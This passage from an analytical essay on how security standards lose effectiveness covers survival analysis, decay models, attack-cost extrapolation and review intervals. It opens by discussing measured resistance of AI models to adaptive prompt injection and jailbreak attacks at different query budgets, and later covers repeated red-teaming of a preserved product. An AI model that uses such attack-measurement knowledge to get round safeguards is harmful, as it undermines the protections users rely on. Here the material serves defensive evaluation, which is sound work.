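The standard also has to state how much effort attackers may use. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that the most robust model in its tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it up to 150 times, and 66% at the largest budget in the study. If a standard required 80% resistance without giving a budget, the same model could pass in one laboratory and fail in another that used a larger budget. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) therefore treats the attacker's AI model,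 the scenario and the search budget as part of the measurement.

The unit used to set the attacker's budget affects how a security test changes over time. A budget of 150 queries stays the same from year to year, which makes results easier to compare, although better attackers will get more out of each query. A budget of $10,000 buys more as computing gets cheaper, so the test becomes harder to pass without anyone revising the standard. A dollar budget is also closer to what a criminal with a fixed amount of money could do. A certificate could state the budget in more than one unit, for example "no universal jailbreak found with 40 hours of expert work and $10,000 of computing".

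Each result needs a date and the exact version of the product and its safeguards. Companies update AI models often, and a result for one version may not apply to the next. If the laboratory also keeps a working copy of the version it tested, it can attack that copy again a year later with the same budget. The copy will not have changed, so a clear rise in the success rate would be evidence that the attacks have improved.

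## Estimating a standard's useful life

Repeated tests can show how much protection a standard has already lost. To predict how long the rest will last, an evaluator also needs a model of how standards fail. The simplest model gives every standard in a group the same chance of failing in any year, regardless of its age. If λ is this hazard rate, the share of the group that is still effective after t years is:

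S(t) = exp(−λt)

If a group of standards has a constant hazard of λ a year, its half-life, the time by which half have failed, is ln 2 ÷ λ years, and the average lifetime is 1 ÷ λ years. With a hazard of 0.2 a year, the half-life is about 3.5 years and the average lifetime is five years.

This 3.5-year half-life describes the average effectiveness of a group of standards, and individual standards may decline differently. Even if every standard stayed fully effective until it suddenly became useless, the group's average would still fall by half in that time.

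A constant hazard also means that a standard in use for 20 years is as likely to fail next year as one published yesterday. This is true of radioactive atoms but may not be true of standards, because attackers learn over time.

### Whether age matters

Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, tested a similar premise on 700 releases of 38 widely used software packages. For each one, they compared the time from release to the first publicly reported exploitable flaw with the time from that flaw to the second. If people found flaws at a constant rate, the first wait would be longer in about half of the releases. It was longer in 431 of them (62%). The median first wait was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. If both waits follow the constant-hazard formula, this ratio means that the rate of discovery rose by about half after somebody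 found the first flaw.

Clark and colleagues call the quiet period after release the honeymoon. Of the first flaws found, 77% also affected earlier versions, where nobody had noticed them, so they were not simply the easy ones. The second flaw may be found faster than the first because it resembles the first, because the tools that found the first still work, or because news of one flaw attracts more attackers. Clark and colleagues didn't test these explanations.

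The size of the effect depends on which flaws are counted. Some releases contained a flaw that was already public when they came out. Including these cases cut the median first wait to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0, the value a constant rate would produce.

In *Blood in the Water*, Clark, Blaze and Smith counted published attacks to look for honeymoons, or early periods with few attacks, outside software. The Needham-Schroeder protocol, which lets two computers confirm each other's identity, had a long quiet period before an attack in 1995. Four more attacks followed in 1996 and another four in 1997. Attacks on hash functions such as MD5 came in similar bursts. Clark and colleagues describe their analysis as cursory, and a count of papers partly measures how popular a target is with researchers.

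The five broken cryptographic standards (DES, MD5, SHA-1, WEP and TLS 1.0) don't show a clear honeymoon. The median time from publication to the first serious weakness was four years, and the median time from that weakness to a practical break was eight. But achieving a practical break is much harder than finding a first weakness, so the two intervals are not really comparable.

Medical guidelines give clearer evidence that the risk of going out of date can rise with age. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes a review in which Shekelle and colleagues estimated that at least a tenth of 17 guidelines were out of date after 3.6 years, and about half after 5.8. If the risk were constant and 10% went out of date in 3.6 years, it would take nearly 24 years for half to do so. These estimates therefore suggest that the risk rose steeply with age, though they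 come from only 17 guidelines.

### Other decay curves

A Weibull curve allows the hazard to change with age:

S(t) = exp(−(t ÷ s)^k)

Here s sets the timescale and k sets the direction of change. The hazard falls with age if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. The three curves in the table all have a half-life of 6.9 years:

| Shape | 10% have failed after | 50% have failed after | 90% have failed after |
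|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.6, falling hazard | 0.3 years | 6.9 years | 51 years |
| k = 1, constant hazard | 1.1 years | 6.9 years | 23 years |
| k = 2, rising hazard | 2.7 years | 6.9 years | 13 years |

A company that can accept a 10% risk of failure could rely on a new standard for less than four months under the first curve and for almost three years under the last. A half-life is therefore not much use for planning unless it comes with a model.

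A logistic curve can describe the effectiveness of one standard as a new attack spreads:

E(t) = E₀ ÷ (1 + exp(r × (t − m)))

The standard has lost half of its initial effectiveness, E₀, by year m, and r determines how fast the loss happens. Effectiveness falls slowly while few attackers know the attack technique, quickly as the technique spreads, and slowly again once most attackers have it. The model assumes that attackers adopt the technique in a single wave, and it is hard to fit early on. If a standard has lost 2% of its effectiveness after one year and 4% after two, the fitted midpoint, m, is about year 6.5. If the second measurement were 3%, the midpoint would be after year 10.

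In a sudden-failure model, a standard's effectiveness stays close to its initial level until someone discovers a powerful attack, and then collapses. The post-quantum scheme SIKE failed this way. Past measurements of the standard help little in predicting the collapse because they show no decline, so the evaluator has to rely on the record of similar standards or on expert judgement.

Some published decay curves are scoring conventions rather than measurements. Tory and Hasan (2025), in *An Evaluation Framework for Network IDS/IPS Datasets*, rate the datasets that developers use to train and test intrusion detection systems, which watch networks for signs of attack. Part of the rating is a temporal relevance score based on this formula:

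relevance = 1 ÷ (1 + age in years ÷ 2)

The curve is a hyperbola, although the paper calls it logistic decay, and it falls fastest at the beginning. Relevance drops to a half after two years and a quarter after six. An exponential curve with the same two-year half-life would fall to an eighth after six years. To calculate the score, the paper applies the formula to the age of the dataset and to the age of each attack technique in it, then multiplies the results. A four-year-old dataset whose techniques are all four years old scores a third of a third, or 11%.

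Tory and Hasan based the two-year constant on earlier work on how long software flaws stay relevant, industry advice to reassess controls every 18 to 24 months, and the rate at which ATT&CK changes. They didn't fit it to any measured loss of detection, and they also cite research in which detection models became much less effective within about two weeks of training. The score may be a sensible way to rank datasets by age, but it can't be used to estimate how long a standard will provide protection.

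### Survival analysis

Survival analysis estimates lifetimes from a group in which some members have failed and others haven't. An evaluator needs each standard's publication date, the date it failed or observation ended, and one definition of failure for the whole group. A standard still effective when observation ended is a censored observation, which adds to the total years of service but not to the number of failures.

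The five broken cryptographic standards lasted a combined 70 years before their practical breaks, which gives a hazard of 0.071 a year and a half-life of 9.7 years. Adding AES, which has gone 25 years without a practical break, lowers the hazard to 0.053 and raises the half-life to 13 years, with a 95% range of about 6 to 41 years. Even this half-life is probably too short, since the first five standards were included because they failed. A proper estimate would include every cryptographic standard from the same period.

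In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) applied survival analysis to zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws without a public patch. Their employer, the research organisation RAND, had obtained a private group's 2002 to 2016 records of 207 exploits, or programs that take advantage of such flaws. An exploit's life began when the group found the flaw and ended when somebody else found and disclosed it. The analysis used 127 exploits with a known starting date and a clear status. Of these, 63 had ended and 64 were censored, meaning that no end had been observed.

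Ablon and Bogart estimated the median life with a Kaplan-Meier curve, which drops at each death by an amount that depends on how many exploits were still under observation. The median was 5.1 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 7.6 years. A quarter of the exploits died within about 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years.

The Kaplan-Meier curve couldn't give an average life because it ended before all the exploits had died. To extend it, Ablon and Bogart compared exponential, Weibull and log-normal curves. All three fitted reasonably well, and they chose the exponential, which has a constant hazard. They estimated that hazard at 0.145 a year, with a range of 0.113 to 0.186. A hazard of 0.145 corresponds to an average life of 6.9 years and a half-life of 4.8 years.

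The constant hazard fits worst at the start. It predicts about 17 deaths in the first year, but the study's life table has 26. Calculated from that table, the hazard is about 0.23 in the first year and 0.11 per year afterward. Flaws may become harder to find with age, or the group may have contained some easy flaws that other people found quickly, leaving mostly hard ones.

The hazard for a mixed group of standards can fall over time even if each standard's own hazard stays constant. Suppose half the standards in a group have a hazard of 0.5 a year and the other half 0.05. The group's hazard starts at 0.275 and falls to about 0.09 after five years, because most of the weaker standards have dropped out of the group.

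Researchers ran into this problem when they studied how often AI agents complete long tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing, or hazard, for each minute that the task would take a human. He abandoned the idea in 2026 after further analysis suggested that the hazard falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that pooled results from different tasks can't separate a falling hazard from a mixture of tasks with different hazards. Running the same task many times can help, but this isn't possible with a standard because it fails only once.

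### What survival data can miss

The method assumes that censored members would have failed at the same rate as the others. This is doubtful here because publishers sometimes withdraw standards they expect to fail, as NIST did with SHA-1 for signatures. If an evaluator ended observation at the withdrawal, SHA-1 would count as a survivor and the estimated half-life would be too long.

A standard can also fail in secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND's dataset is small and may be unusual, and that a flaw's public disclosure differs from its rediscovery by a foreign intelligence agency. An attacker who breaks a standard has less reason to announce it than a researcher does, so the standard may have failed years before its publicly known failure date.

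Publishers' records are easier to get, but they measure how long guidance goes unchanged, not how long it stays effective. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,182 recommendations from NICE, the body that writes clinical guidance for England. The median recommendation lasted 739 days before it was updated or withdrawn. Recommendations about drugs lasted a median of 335 days, compared with 775 for other treatments, so a single lifetime for a whole document can hide large differences between its parts.

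Assuming a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of update or withdrawal every day, would have misled NICE about how long its recommendations last. The overall rate of updates and withdrawals was about 0.00155 a day, which implies a half-life of 448 days. The actual median was much longer because many recommendations ended at about the same time. The estimated share still in force fell from a half to a quarter in only 42 days, which suggests that the editors dealt with them in batches.

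*Factors Influencing the Lifetime of Telecommunication and Information Technology Standards* (Blind, 2008) found that formal standards have shorter lives where technology changes faster. But a publisher can replace a standard that still works or leave a useless one in force, so a standard's time in force doesn't measure how long it provides protection.

The group of designs studied can affect the estimate more than the choice of survival curve. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) examined 69 designs that entered NIST's post-quantum competition in 2017. Researchers broke 20 of them (29%) during the first round, which ended in January 2019. Earlier work on 15 AES candidates had put the chance of a break within 12 months at about a third. That annual rate corresponds to a half-life of 1.7 years, but it applies to new proposals, not to a standard like AES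 that came through the selection.

A newly selected group has the opposite problem. Judges leave out designs they know are broken, so the group starts with a perfect record, and hidden weaknesses like SIKE's take time to appear.

Bernstein also discusses a model in which every cryptographic system is breakable and has its own failure rate. Any break seems to confirm this model, and a system's survival can't refute it because the system may still break later. A half-life for a single standard is untestable for the same reason, unless the evaluator ties it to a group of similar standards or to repeated measurements of effectiveness.

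### Extrapolating the cost of an attack

If an attack has a measurable cost, an evaluator can estimate when a given attacker will be able to afford it. For an attack that costs C today, a cost that halves every h years and an attacker with a fixed budget B, the time left is:

T = h × log₂(C ÷ B)

An attack that costs $10 million is 1,000 times too expensive for an attacker with $10,000. If the cost halves every year, the attacker can afford it in about ten years. If it halves every 18 months, that takes about 15 years, and if it halves every three years, about 30. Lenstra and Verheul's method for choosing key lengths is a fuller version of this calculation that also allows for growing budgets.

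The method needs several cost estimates for the same attack and a good reason to expect the trend to continue. It fails when someone finds a different attack, so T is the latest date at which this attacker succeeds if the trend holds, not the most likely date. Most safeguards on AI models do not yet have enough dated prices for attacks on an unchanged system to calculate a trend.

For encryption, the evaluator must also consider how long the data must stay secret. Mosca's inequality adds that period to the years needed to replace the encryption. If the total exceeds the time until an attack becomes feasible, the organisation is already late in starting the replacement. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) gives typical secrecy periods of 5 to 10 years for payment data and 25 to 50 years or more for health records.

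Suppose an attack on a standard will become affordable in 15 years. A payment company that must keep data secret for ten years and needs two years to replace the standard can wait three years before starting. A hospital that must keep data secret for 25 years should have started at least ten years ago.

### Repeated red-teaming at fixed effort

The most direct way to measure decay is to attack a preserved copy of a product at intervals, with the same budget each time. To calculate effectiveness, the evaluator also needs an unprotected version for comparison.

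In a hypothetical example, every attack succeeds against the unprotected version. Against the compliant version, 10 of 100 attempts succeed in the first test and 25 of 100 succeed two years later, so effectiveness falls from 0.90 to 0.75. The success rate rises by 15 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 5 to 25. If the decline continued in a straight line, effectiveness would reach 0.50 a little over three years after the second test. Uncertainty in the slope alone widens that estimate to between 2 and 11 years.

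The calculation treats the 100 attempts as independent. If one person made them all by varying a single idea, the true uncertainty would be larger. The decline may also not follow a straight line. In Tang and colleagues' study of static analysers, for instance, one tool's average loss was greater over five years than over six.

Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, combine tests like these with other evidence to estimate how often attackers will exploit flaws in an organisation's systems. They start from a public scoring system called EPSS, which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. They reduce this chance according to how well the organisation's controls work, and then convert the result, P, into a hazard over t days:

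λ = −ln(1 − P) ÷ t

If a flaw has a 10% chance of being exploited within 30 days and a control stops 70% of exploitation, the chance that the flaw is exploited despite the control, P, is 3% over those 30 days, and the hazard is about 0.001 a day.

The model represents uncertainty about a control's effectiveness with a beta distribution, a probability curve over values from 0 to 1. For someone who starts with no information and sees the control block k of n attacks, the distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). Shaffer and Voicu recommend using tests because a control's own logs leave out the attacks it fails to detect. A control that stops the 70% of attacks it can detect and misses the rest will appear almost perfect in its logs.

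Shaffer and Voicu fitted a Weibull model, which lets the hazard change as a flaw ages, to 1,362 entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. The shape parameter was 0.605, which means the hazard falls with age. But the catalogue contains only flaws that attackers have used, so the fit has no censored observations. Part of the fall may come from mixing easy and difficult flaws.

The model doesn't include decay in the controls themselves, which the paper lists as future work. Leaving it out matters if an organisation keeps adding new test results to old ones. In the example with two tests, the control blocked 165 of 200 attacks in total. The combined estimate is 0.82, with a 95% range of about 0.77 to 0.87, which excludes both the original effectiveness of 0.90 and the latest figure of 0.75. Giving old tests less weight would help, but choosing the weights requires assuming a rate of decay.

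### Weighted coverage

Coverage, the share of catalogued techniques that a standard addresses, can provide an early warning because it can be measured before failures occur. Weighting techniques by how often attackers use them requires a mapping from controls to techniques and data on attackers' behavior. Tory and Hasan calculate weights by searching ATT&CK's records for attackers associated with an industry and counting the techniques those attackers use. A bank and a hospital can therefore get different results from the same dataset.

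They also automate part of the mapping with a language model that compares attack descriptions. In a test on 14 attack types with known answers, their default model chose the main technique for three, another correct technique for six, and a wrong one or none for the other five. An evaluator who mapped a standard this way could easily mistake mapping errors for a change in coverage.

Even with a perfect mapping, an evaluator couldn't estimate a standard's useful life from coverage alone, because a standard can lose effectiveness while its coverage stays the same. To predict from a trend in coverage when a standard will stop being effective, the evaluator would have to show that coverage and effectiveness had changed together in the past, for example by red-teaming the same product in several years. Without that evidence, a drop in weighted coverage is only a reason to run new tests.

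### Structured expert forecasts

Experts can take account of a discovery before it causes any failures. In a structured forecast, each expert separately estimates the chance that effectiveness will fall below a stated threshold by a given date. The question has to be precise enough to settle later. "Will a team with $10,000 succeed in more than half of its attempts by the end of 2029?" can be checked, but "Will the standard become outdated?" is too vague.

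Shaffer and Voicu use a survey of this kind to get a first estimate of a control's effectiveness. Each expert gives a median and a value they are 90% sure the true figure won't exceed. The model then averages the experts' distributions, giving more weight to those who rate their own expertise highly. Shaffer and Voicu concede that this weighting is not mathematically valid but use it as a practical compromise.

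Averaging experts' estimates can hide disagreement. If three experts put the chance that a standard will fail within five years at 10%, 20% and 90%, the average is 40%, which none of them believes. The third may know about an attack that the others haven't heard of, so it is better to publish all three estimates and ask the experts for their reasons.

A standard's useful life is hard to estimate mainly because few standards fail during an expert's career, so experts get little practice and little feedback on their forecasts. Past errors have gone in both directions. Forecasts of 1024-bit RSA's failure were too early, and hardly anyone foresaw the end of SIKE.

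### A worked estimate

The data in this example are invented. An evaluator follows 20 similar standards for a combined 60 standard-years. Six fall below the chosen threshold, and the other 14 are censored. Assuming a constant hazard:

λ = 6 ÷ 60 = 0.1 a year

half-life = ln 2 ÷ 0.1 = 6.9 years

The average lifetime is ten years. (It is a coincidence that the half-life here equals the average life of the exploits in RAND's study.)

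With only six failures, the range is wide. If the true expected number were 2.2, six or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were 13.1, six or fewer would also occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing these limits by 60 gives a hazard between 0.037 and 0.218 a year, and a half-life between about 3 and 19 years. The estimated chance that a standard survives its first five years is 61%, with a range of 34% to 83%.

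More data would narrow the range slowly. With 24 failures in 240 standard-years, the half-life would still be 6.9 years, but the range would be about 5 to 11 years. The limits also assume that failures are independent. If one discovery had broken three of the six standards, the evaluator would have seen only four separate events, and the range would need to be wider.

Evaluators commonly leave out data in two ways that would change the central estimate. Suppose the six failed standards had lasted three years each. An evaluator who mistakenly left out the surviving standards would divide six failures by 18 years and get a half-life of 2.1 years. An evaluator who rejected two of the failures as poor implementation would divide four failures by 60 years and get 10.4 years. The second evaluator might be right, so an estimate should list the failures it counts.

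### A new standard with no failures

An AI standard that has been out for two years without failing has an estimated hazard of zero and an infinite estimated half-life, which is too optimistic. The rule of three gives a more useful estimate. After a total of T years with no failures, the upper 95% limit on the hazard is about 3 ÷ T. A standard with a higher hazard would have had less than a 5% chance of lasting that long, because exp(−3) is about 0.05.

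After two years without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5 a year. The half-life could be as short as ln 2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.46 years, or about five and a half months, in which case the standard was lucky to survive its first year. The same record is also consistent with a standard that will last for decades.

Ten similar standards that each went two years without a failure would lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.15 a year, which means a half-life of at least 4.6 years. One standard would need 20 years without a failure to provide as much evidence. AI standards are too new for that, and the systems they cover will probably have changed greatly by then.

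An evaluator can instead use evidence from older standards. Adding the AI standard's two years to the invented group of older standards gives six failures in 62 years and a half-life of 7.2 years. Almost all of the data come from the older standards, so the estimate is reliable only if the AI standard belongs in their group. Many published defences for language models were defeated quickly, which suggests that it may not.

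The two quiet years may be even weaker evidence than the rule of three implies. During a honeymoon period, a product stays safe because few people have studied it. If nobody has tried to defeat the standard, the evaluator can learn almost nothing about its hazard from those two years. The number of serious attempts and the effort behind them would measure exposure better than elapsed time.

### Reporting an estimate

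Readers can check or update an estimate only if they know what went into it. The following template covers the main choices, using the invented group of 20 standards as an example:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Threshold | A standard fails when its effectiveness drops below 0.50 |
| Attacker assumed | Knows the standard and has 40 hours of expert time and $10,000 of computing |
| Data | 20 standards, 60 standard-years, six failures (listed with dates) and 14 censored observations |
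| Model | Constant hazard, with independent failures |
| Estimate and range | Half of the group fails within 6.9 years; 95% range 3 to 19 years |
| Event that voids the estimate | A published attack that defeats a control the standards share, at a cost within the assumed budget |

The threshold and the attacker belong at the top because changing either can change a standard's status from surviving to failed. The 95% range covers only sampling error, so an evaluator who is unsure about the model should also calculate the result with a rising and a falling hazard, and publish all three results. For a new standard with no failures, the range should give the lower limit of the half-life, here five and a half months, and leave the upper limit open.

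The last item in the template, the event that would void the estimate, is easy to forget. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) argues that "all security claims have a lifetime" because each claim refers to a particular system and a particular model of the attacker. If attackers gain an ability that the model left out, the claim no longer applies, even if the original reasoning was sound. A change in the protected system can have the same effect. For a standard on text-only chatbots, the voiding event might be an update that lets the chatbot make payments. If the template lists that event, the operator knows to stop relying on the estimate on the day of the update, before any theft occurs.

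## Choosing when to review, renew or withdraw a standard

Most review dates follow a fixed interval, commonly five years, rather than an estimate of the standard's useful life. A review checks whether the text still fits, while withdrawal ends official support for the standard. Many schemes also set an end date on the product certificates they issue, and holders can sometimes renew them.

### Intervals in use

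| Standard or scheme | Interval | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and European (CEN) standards | Five years | The publisher confirms, revises or withdraws the text |
| Common Criteria certificates | Five years | The product moves to an archive unless it passes a reassessment |
| FIPS 140-3 certificates | Five years | The product leaves the active list |
| AIUC-1 | Three months | The owner updates the text, and certified companies face new tests |
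| PSA Certified certificates | None | The scheme recommends considering renewal every year |
| Internet standards (IETF) | None | Nothing, unless somebody proposes a change |

CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, starts a review of a standard five years after publication, or earlier if a member or the European Commission asks for one. CEN's *Review of European Standards* makes an exception for standards that are identical to an ISO standard. ISO reviews those, and CEN follows its decision.

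ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, came out in 2023, and Trout and colleagues expect a revision cycle of about five years. Revising an ISO standard takes several years, according to Security Magazine's *Revisions released around internationally recognized information security standards*. If ISO reviews 42001 in 2028 and needs two years to revise it, companies will still be seeking certification against the 2023 text in 2030.

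Common Criteria is an international scheme in which laboratories evaluate products such as smart cards and firewalls. Its certificates used to have no end date, but since June 2019 they have lasted five years by default. *Certificate validity* (2021), a procedure from the scheme's development board (CCDB), calls this limit purely administrative, as it determines how long a product stays on the public list. Technically, a certificate is valid only on the day of issue, because nobody can predict how attack methods will develop. The board chose five years as a compromise between the needs of certification bodies and businesses. A product that passes a reassessment against current attacks gets another five years.

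A July 2025 copy of Common Criteria's *Certified Products List* had 1,786 current entries and 4,417 archived ones, so 71% were archived. That percentage can't be used as a failure rate because an archived product may resist attacks as well as ever. Its manufacturer may have stopped selling it or decided not to pay for a reassessment.

PSA Certified, a scheme for the security of chips and connected devices, never ends a certificate. It warns that confidence in a certificate declines over time and leaves buyers to judge by how much, but few buyers have the information to do so.

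The largest recent retirement is that of FIPS 140-2, a 2001 US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that carries out encryption. The US Secretary of Commerce approved its successor, FIPS 140-3, in March 2019, and NIST's validation programme stopped accepting new products under the old standard in April 2022. The remaining certificates were due to move to a historical list on 21 September 2026, seven and a half years after the approval of FIPS 140-3 (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). Agencies may continue to buy and use the old modules for existing systems.

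NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* describes few major changes to the technical requirements, so the retirement is not evidence that the old modules had become weak. The new standard takes those requirements from a 2012 ISO document, so they were already 14 years old when the changeover ended.

AIUC-1, a standard for companies' AI agents, is at the other extreme, with updates every quarter. The update of 15 April 2026 changed or added 14 requirements and 23 controls, according to CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026*.

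A written review schedule achieves little if nobody has to follow it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS and many other internet protocols, once called for annual reviews of standards that had stayed at the same stage for two years. It dropped this rule in 2011 because the reviews were not happening, BTW Media reports, and it now sets no review cycle.

### Drafting time and expected life

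NIST published SP 800-100, an information security handbook for managers, in October 2006. NIST asked for suggestions for a first revision on 9 January 2024 (*Information Security Handbook*, 2024) and released the draft 33 months later, on 21 October 2026, with comments due by 4 December (NIST, *News & Updates*). The first edition had by then been in use for 20 years. ATLAS, which now has monthly releases, could go through more than 30 in those 33 months.

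The long wait probably did less harm here than it would have elsewhere, because the handbook gives executives an overview and refers them to other NIST publications for details. A chapter on governance can stay useful for much longer than a list of approved ciphers. ExecutiveGov reports that the draft follows the structure of the 2024 edition of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

Documents about urgent changes can also take a long time to publish. In 2024, Moody and colleagues drafted NIST's plan for moving to post-quantum cryptography. NIST published the final version on 27 October 2026, after a presidential order had already set deadlines for priority federal systems.

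After a standard is published, products that use it still need certificates. The widely used encryption library OpenSSL added two of NIST's post-quantum algorithms in April 2025, but its validated module got a FIPS certificate only in November 2026, about 19 months later. Software suppliers then have to build the validated module into their own products. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, found that by December only 23 of 854 validation records covered either algorithm. Hurst warns that a regulated organisation can face a deadline with no permitted product that meets it.

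New FIPS certificates last five years. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* lists the certificate for the Go programming language's module as valid until 12 November 2031. If OpenSSL's certificate also lasts five years, the wait for validation will have used about a quarter of the time between the software's release and the certificate's expiry. Federal agencies can't use the new module until it is validated, because NIST treats data protected by unvalidated cryptography as unencrypted.

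Standards for AI security vary in the same way. ETSI published a specification for securing AI models and systems, TS 104 223, in April 2025, three months after the UK code of practice it builds on. By early 2026 ETSI had turned it into a European Standard, EN 304 223. CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, have been slower. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards to support the EU's AI Act, including one on cybersecurity, but they missed the April 2025 deadline. ISO released a public draft of its guidance on threats to AI systems, ISO/IEC 27090, in 2025. CEN usually reviews a standard after five years, so one published in 2027 would come up for review in 2032.

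Slow drafting matters less when there is no attacker. Trout and colleagues describe how Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing body, investigated in 1995 a type of circuit breaker that detects dangerous electrical arcs. A standard followed in late 1996, and the national electrical code required the breakers from 1999. The four-year process was tolerable because electrical arcs don't change in response to a new breaker. Trout and colleagues accept that standards for AI agents will have to change far faster.

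### A formula for the review interval

Suppose each revision costs c, and the yearly loss from outdated requirements grows by a for each year of the standard's age. When the text is t years old, the loss is running at a × t per year. Over an interval of T years, this adds up to aT²/2. Adding the cost of one revision and dividing by T gives the average yearly cost:

c/T + aT/2

The first term falls as the interval gets longer, and the second rises. Their sum is lowest when they are equal:

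T = √(2c ÷ a)

If c is 8 and a is 1, both in millions of dollars, the best interval is four years. If attackers start improving faster and a rises to 4, the best interval drops to two years.

| Interval | Average yearly cost, a = 1 | Average yearly cost, a = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| 2 years | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 years | 4.2 | 8.7 |
| 4 years | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 years | 4.1 | 11.6 |
| 8 years | 5.0 | 17.0 |

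An interval that is half or twice the best one raises the average cost by only 25%. Because the formula takes a square root, an evaluator would have to misestimate *a* by a factor of four to be that far off. A rough estimate of decay is therefore good enough to choose an interval, even if it is too rough to predict when a standard will fail.

The value of a could be estimated from takeover counts, as in the earlier hypothetical example of home cameras. Among 10,000 compliant cameras, takeovers rose from 200 in the first year to 800 in the fifth, or by 150 a year. If each takeover costs $100, a is $15,000. A revision that costs $120,000 would then be worth making every four years.

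The cost of a revision should include what companies spend to comply with the new text. In the example with c = 8, drafting might cost $1 million and 700 companies might spend $10,000 each. If twice as many companies used the standard, c would rise to 15, but a would double because twice as many companies would suffer the losses. The best interval would hardly change, at 3.9 years, so a standard's popularity is a poor reason to revise it less often.

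### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a revision takes effect immediately. If the new text reflects the attacks known when drafting began, and takes effect L years later, the average yearly cost rises by a × L. With NIST's 33 months, L is 2.75. The lowest cost then rises from 4 to 6.75 if a is 1, and from 8 to 19 if a is 4. When a is 4, the best interval is still two years, so work on each revision would have to start before the previous one was finished.

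Faster drafting can therefore help more than more frequent revision. With a = 4, switching from a four-year to a two-year interval saves 2 a year, while cutting drafting time by a year saves 4.

Steady growth in losses is also an assumption, and it doesn't hold when a discovery suddenly breaks the standard. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a discovery that costs 20 a year until the publisher changes the standard. If the publisher acts only at scheduled four-year reviews, the problem lasts two years on average, and the expected cost is 0.1 × 20 × 2 = 4 a year, as much as all the other costs in the first example combined. An emergency change within three months would reduce this to 0.5, which is lower than any review interval suited to gradual decay could achieve.

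The people who choose the interval may not bear all the costs either. A publisher that counted all the losses but only its own $1 million drafting cost would choose an interval of 1.4 years. One of the 700 companies would prefer nearly 12 years if it spent $10,000 on each revision and bore only a tenth of the losses from attacks on its products, with its customers bearing the rest.

Finally, the formula assumes that every revision restores all the lost protection. A real revision may miss some new attacks or introduce mistakes, and would then be worth less than the formula implies.

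### Keeping up with attackers or keeping the rules stable

Standards may need frequent revision because the systems they protect change quickly. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles about every four months, and note that researchers keep developing new ways to attack these systems. A detailed requirement can easily become irrelevant within a year. Trout and colleagues also report strong industry demand for standards bodies to work faster, although some of the report's authors work for AIUC-1's owner and so have an interest in this view.

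The argument for keeping a standard stable is that each time it changes, companies have to change their products, auditors have to learn the new rules, and laboratories have to test against them. If a standard changed every quarter and certification took 19 months, as it did for OpenSSL, six new versions would come out during one certification. Buyers would also struggle to compare two products with certificates for different versions.

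Other documents can also depend on a standard. When the IETF retired TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in 2021, it had to update many other specifications, according to BTW Media. Hospitals, schools and small networks often have equipment they can't replace quickly. If a new requirement is too demanding for that equipment, they may keep running old software or turn the protection off, which makes security worse.

There is also a legal argument for keeping standards stable. Trout and colleagues note that American courts tend to use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to decide whether a company took reasonable care, and rarely refer to ISO's main information security standard. Without a widely recognised standard, the results of such cases are harder to predict, and a document that changes every few months may have trouble becoming widely recognised.

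Outcome requirements can keep a standard's text stable. ETSI's rule that password guessing must be "impracticable" could stay in force for decades, but the computing power allowed in the test would go out of date. A laboratory can update the test method quickly, but fewer people may scrutinise the change. Outcome requirements are also harder to check, because testing resistance to a capable attacker requires an actual attack.

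Much of the disagreement goes away if different parts of a standard can change at different speeds. BTW Media separates the threat, the security objective, the technical control, the circumstances in which people must use it, and the arrangements for moving from old systems to new ones. The objective of keeping messages secret, for example, has outlasted DES and may well outlast the ciphers now in use.

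### Why old controls stay

Frequent revision can make a standard longer without making it better. Dekker (2025), in *Uncertainty in Security*, calls the result "cyber senescence", in which security controls of uncertain value accumulate until the whole system becomes less resilient.

It is easy to persuade managers that one more control will improve security, but harder to persuade them to remove one. Anyone who proposes removing a control has to answer the claim that this will make the organisation less secure, and the researcher Cormac Herley has argued that no observation can disprove such a claim. A year without a break-in, for example, may just mean that nobody attacked. Executives who may be personally liable under recent EU laws have a further reason to keep every control, and security companies profit from selling new ones.

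Dekker uses the 2024 CrowdStrike outage to show that protective software adds its own risks. A faulty update to the company's security software crashed about 8.5 million computers, which disrupted hospitals, hotels and ports.

The evidence for the wider claim is thin. Dekker says that NIST's Cybersecurity Framework grew from 400 controls to about 1,200, but those numbers probably describe SP 800-53, NIST's much longer catalogue of controls. Growth alone doesn't show that the added controls are useless. The lecture supports the idea of ageing with an analogy to the short life of the octopus and offers no measurements of resilience. Publishers do sometimes relax or remove rules, as CISA did in June 2026 when it let agencies leave many low-risk flaws until the next upgrade.

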